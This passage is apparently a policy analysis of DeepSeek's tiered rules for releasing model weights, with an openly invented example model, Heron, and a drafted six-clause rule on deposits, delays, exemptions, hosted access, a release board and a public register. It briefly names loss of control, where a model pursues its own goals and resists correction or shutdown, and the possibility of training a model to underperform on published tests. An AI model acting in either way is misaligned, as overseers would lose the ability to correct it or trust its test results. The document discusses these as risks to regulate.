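- **Loss of control**, where a model pursues goals of its own and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists three questions that DeepSeek's evaluators answer in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in the release channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) points out that a model that can deceive people but rarely does is safer than one that often does. For open weights, though, the model's tendencies should count for less, because users can change them by fine-tuning.

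The evaluators then compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and put it in one of three tiers. They do this separately for each area, because a model that ranks modestly overall could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
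| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without server-side safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

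A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. The company took its categories of red line from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The categories depend on where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

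### Three weak points

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews notes. Comparing the model with others still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the tests. Nobody has said how large a "sufficient" margin is, so two honest committees could disagree about the same results.

The people who decide whether to release the product also work for the company. Some of them presumably want it released, and all of them depend on its success. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

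Finally, DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The model card, which accompanies each release, must summarise the test results and give reasons for the decision. But outsiders would have to trust the safety margin calculation, which matters most for an L3 model. Crystallographers asked for similar trust when they were allowed to publish a structure and withhold the measurements for four years.

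### One model in three tiers

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer with the same policy finishes training a model called Heron. Its evaluators score each model from 0 to 100 in each area, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. (Both the model and the scores are invented.)

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Heron | Best closed model | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 60 | 60 | L3 |
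| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 50 | 65 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 45 | 55 | L2 |
| Chemistry and biology | 50 | 40 | 70 | L1 |

The strictest tier effectively determines whether the developer can publish Heron's weights. The analysis must find a sufficient safety margin for cyberattacks. The developer must also meet the L2 conditions for manipulation and loss of control, and get the committee's approval. Chemistry and biology need only the usual assessment.

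Averaging the scores would have hidden the problem. The averages are about 39 for the best open-weight model, 49 for Heron and 63 for the best closed model, which would put Heron well within L2.

If the analysts can't show a margin, the developer can still offer Heron through hosted access, provided it passes the separate assessment for that channel. A hospital that wanted to run a model on its own computers would have to use an older one.

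The developer could also try to weaken the dangerous ability. 观察者网 mentions that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced plans to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. If a modified Heron scored 25 for cyberattacks, it would drop to L1 in that area, and the developer would no longer need to show a margin. But the lower score would offer little assurance if a week of fine-tuning could bring it back to 60.

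### Six months later

In March, a closed developer starts selling a model that scores 65 for cyberattacks. Heron immediately falls from L3 to L2 in that area, so its developer no longer needs a documented safety margin. Attackers still can't download anything as good as Heron, so publishing it would be about as dangerous as before, even though the rule is now looser.

In July, a rival publishes the weights of a model that is stronger than Heron in every area. Closed models have also improved.

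| Risk area | Heron | Best open-weight model in July | Best closed model in July | Heron's new tier | Is Heron above a fixed limit of 55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 70 | 80 | L1 | Yes, as in January |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 75 | L1 | No |
| Loss of control | 45 | 50 | 65 | L1 | No |
| Chemistry and biology | 40 | 55 | 80 | L1 | No |

Heron is now L1 throughout, although its weights have not changed. The developer can publish it after the usual assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

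Heron would add little risk once attackers have something better, but each release makes the next one easier to justify. This is the usual weakness of judging models by marginal risk. DeepSeek partly addresses it, because its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. It has also promised not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. These provisions might stop an L1 release, but only if the company's own staff chose to apply them that way.

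The definitions can also conflict. Suppose the rival's weights scored 70 for cyberattacks while the best closed model still scored 60. Heron would be L1 because it scores below the best open-weight model, but also L3 because it equals the best closed model. A drafter should specify that the stricter tier applies.

With an absolute threshold, only Heron's own score matters. If the limit is 55 in every area, Heron is over it for cyberattacks in January and still over it in July. The developer can tell whether Heron is over the limit without knowing what anyone else is about to release, and a competitor's carelessness doesn't lower the standard. An absolute threshold also avoids restricting harmless models. Under a relative threshold, GPT-2 might have been L3 for manipulation in early 2019 because there was little to compare it with.

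But a fixed number gets out of date. Companies may fix the flaws a test relies on, or users may find ways to get much more out of the same model. The number can also keep Heron private long after everyone has something better. It therefore seems best to use an absolute threshold to start a review, and the comparison with other models when deciding how long to wait.

### Clause 1: what triggers the duty

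> Before publishing a model's weights, a developer must run the testing institute's published tests without server-side safeguards. If the model exceeds the limit in any risk area, the developer must deposit the weights with the institute. The institute must review its limits every six months.

The main choice is between a precise trigger, which is easier to obey, and a broad one, which is harder to evade. American biologists have tried both, first with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins that might not have covered a new natural strain, and later with a description broad enough to delay tuberculosis research. The draft uses a precise trigger because frequent reviews make it less risky.

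The institute should be able to raise a limit only if it can show that defences have improved. If it could raise the limit just because newer models score higher, it would in effect be applying the relative rule.

A developer could cheat by underreporting its scores or by training the model to do badly on the published tests. The institute should therefore keep some tests secret and be able to call in any model for checking. Requiring developers to deposit every large model would be a stronger safeguard, but it would give thieves many more weights to steal from one place.

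### Clause 2: when the delay ends

> The developer may publish the weights three months after depositing them. The institute must end the delay early if an equally capable model is already public, and may extend it only under clause 5.

DeepSeek can pause a release, but it hasn't set a time limit on the pause. An end date, like the one on a Protein Data Bank hold, stops a developer or regulator from using safety as an excuse to delay a release forever, but an open-ended delay gives testers more time if they need it.

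The rule also has to specify what happens if the institute hasn't acted by the last day. Requiring permission would let an overworked institute block a harmless model by doing nothing, while automatic release could let a dangerous one through. The draft makes release automatic because most models will probably be harmless enough, and clause 5 covers the rest.

The institute should judge whether a rival is "equally capable" by comparing what the two models can do at a similar cost. A rival with the same test score may need ten times as much hardware, which would put it out of reach of many attackers.

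### Clause 3: exemptions with published reasons

> The institute may exempt a developer from any of these duties for up to one year. It must publish the developer's name, the reason for the exemption and the evidence for it, leaving out only details that would help someone cause harm.

Some requests for exemptions will be reasonable. For instance, a university may have trained a model on restricted medical records and be legally unable to give the weights to the institute. A rule with no exemptions would be simpler and would spare the institute a lot of lobbying, but it would make no allowance for such cases.

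The institute has to publish the reason because in cases like AlphaFold 3, outsiders couldn't tell whether the concern was drug sales or biosecurity. If the reason is a hazard, testers should investigate it.

Companies will object that publishing the evidence will expose trade secrets, and sometimes it will. They could reasonably keep their training methods confidential, but they should have to publish the reason and the test results that support it. An L3 release under DeepSeek's policy is also a kind of exemption, so the safety margin should be public too.

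### Clause 4: access during the delay

> During the delay, the developer must give approved testers and defenders hosted access with fewer safeguards. It must answer applications within 28 days, or within three working days in an emergency. If it misses a deadline, the institute must decide. Anyone refused or cut off must receive written reasons and may appeal to an outside panel, which has 14 days to rule.

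The deadlines follow from the three-month delay. A bank that gets an answer in 28 days has about nine weeks to test its systems with Heron before criminals can download it. A bank that is refused and wins an appeal still has about seven weeks. If the developer took as long to answer as some genetic data access committees do, the bank would have almost no time to test.

A reviewer in a hurry may approve an impostor or refuse anyone unfamiliar. Hurried review is more tolerable with hosted access than with a download, because the developer can close an impostor's account.

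The draft leaves the first decision on each application with the developer and gives the appeal to someone else, which the geneticists' system didn't do. Having the institute handle all the applications would be fairer to the developer's competitors, but the developer already knows many of its customers and can check them faster.

### Clause 5: who decides about a hazard

> If testers find a serious hazard, the institute may ask an independent release board to extend the delay. The board must decide within 30 days, and its decision binds the developer. The board must name the event that would end any extension and must reconsider the extension at least every six months. If the board misses a deadline, the case goes to a court, which has 14 days to rule. The weights stay private in the meantime.

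DeepSeek's internal committee has some advantages. Its members know the model, can meet the same afternoon, and don't have to send dangerous test results to anyone. A public board would be slower, and the government might fill it with political allies.

An outside board is still preferable for the draft rule, because the company that bears the cost of a delay shouldn't decide whether the public needs one. The board also needs the power to make binding decisions, which the advisers on the H5N1 papers lacked. The company's own committee could still refuse a release before the case reached the board, and its staff could explain the model to the board's members.

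The institute should have to prove its case, as the Supreme Court required of film censors. The developer should also be able to challenge an extension in court without waiting for the next review.

### Clause 6: a record that outsiders can check

> The institute must issue a number for each deposit. It must keep a public record of the file's hash, the test results, every decision and the reasons for it, leaving out details that would help someone cause harm. It must also keep every earlier version of the record. A developer that publishes a model covered by clause 1 must include the number.

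DeepSeek's model cards are a good start. According to 程, each must describe the model's design, licence, intended uses, known limitations and training data, and confirm that the company has assessed the model under the policy. But the company writes the card and can change it. The policy disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day, and the public had to rely on copies that users had saved.

An outside register would cost more, but a developer couldn't quietly edit it. A hosting site could also use the number and the hash to confirm that the developer had uploaded the file the institute tested.

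Developers may worry that the register will reveal their plans to competitors. The institute could hide an entry until the developer announces the model, as the Protein Data Bank does with structures on hold. It should publish the entry at once if the weights leak.

### Heron under the new draft

Heron's developer deposits the weights on 4 January 2027 because the model scored 60 for cyberattacks, above the limit of 55. If the testers find nothing serious, the developer can publish on 4 April, three months before the rival. In that case the redraft is more generous than DeepSeek's policy, which could have kept Heron private for as long as the company failed to show a margin.

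Now suppose that in February the testers find that Heron can break into a widely used kind of office server without help. The institute asks the board for an extension, and on 1 March the board agrees. The board specifies that the delay will end when a fix is installed on at least 90% of known servers, and it must review the case by 1 September. Meanwhile, approved companies use the hosted version to check whether their own servers are vulnerable.

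In July the rival's weights come out. Under DeepSeek's tiers, Heron would drop to L1 that day. Under the redraft, the institute first tests whether the rival can carry out the same attack at a similar cost. If it can, the delay no longer protects anyone and must end. If the rival needs far more expensive hardware, publishing Heron would still make the attack available to many more people, so the board could reasonably keep Heron private until the servers are fixed.

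Heron's developer would probably complain that it had waited while the rival had not. If the rival had broken the same rule, the government could fine it. If the rival was in a country without such a rule, the complaint would be fair, and the early end in clause 2 would make up for only part of the developer's loss.
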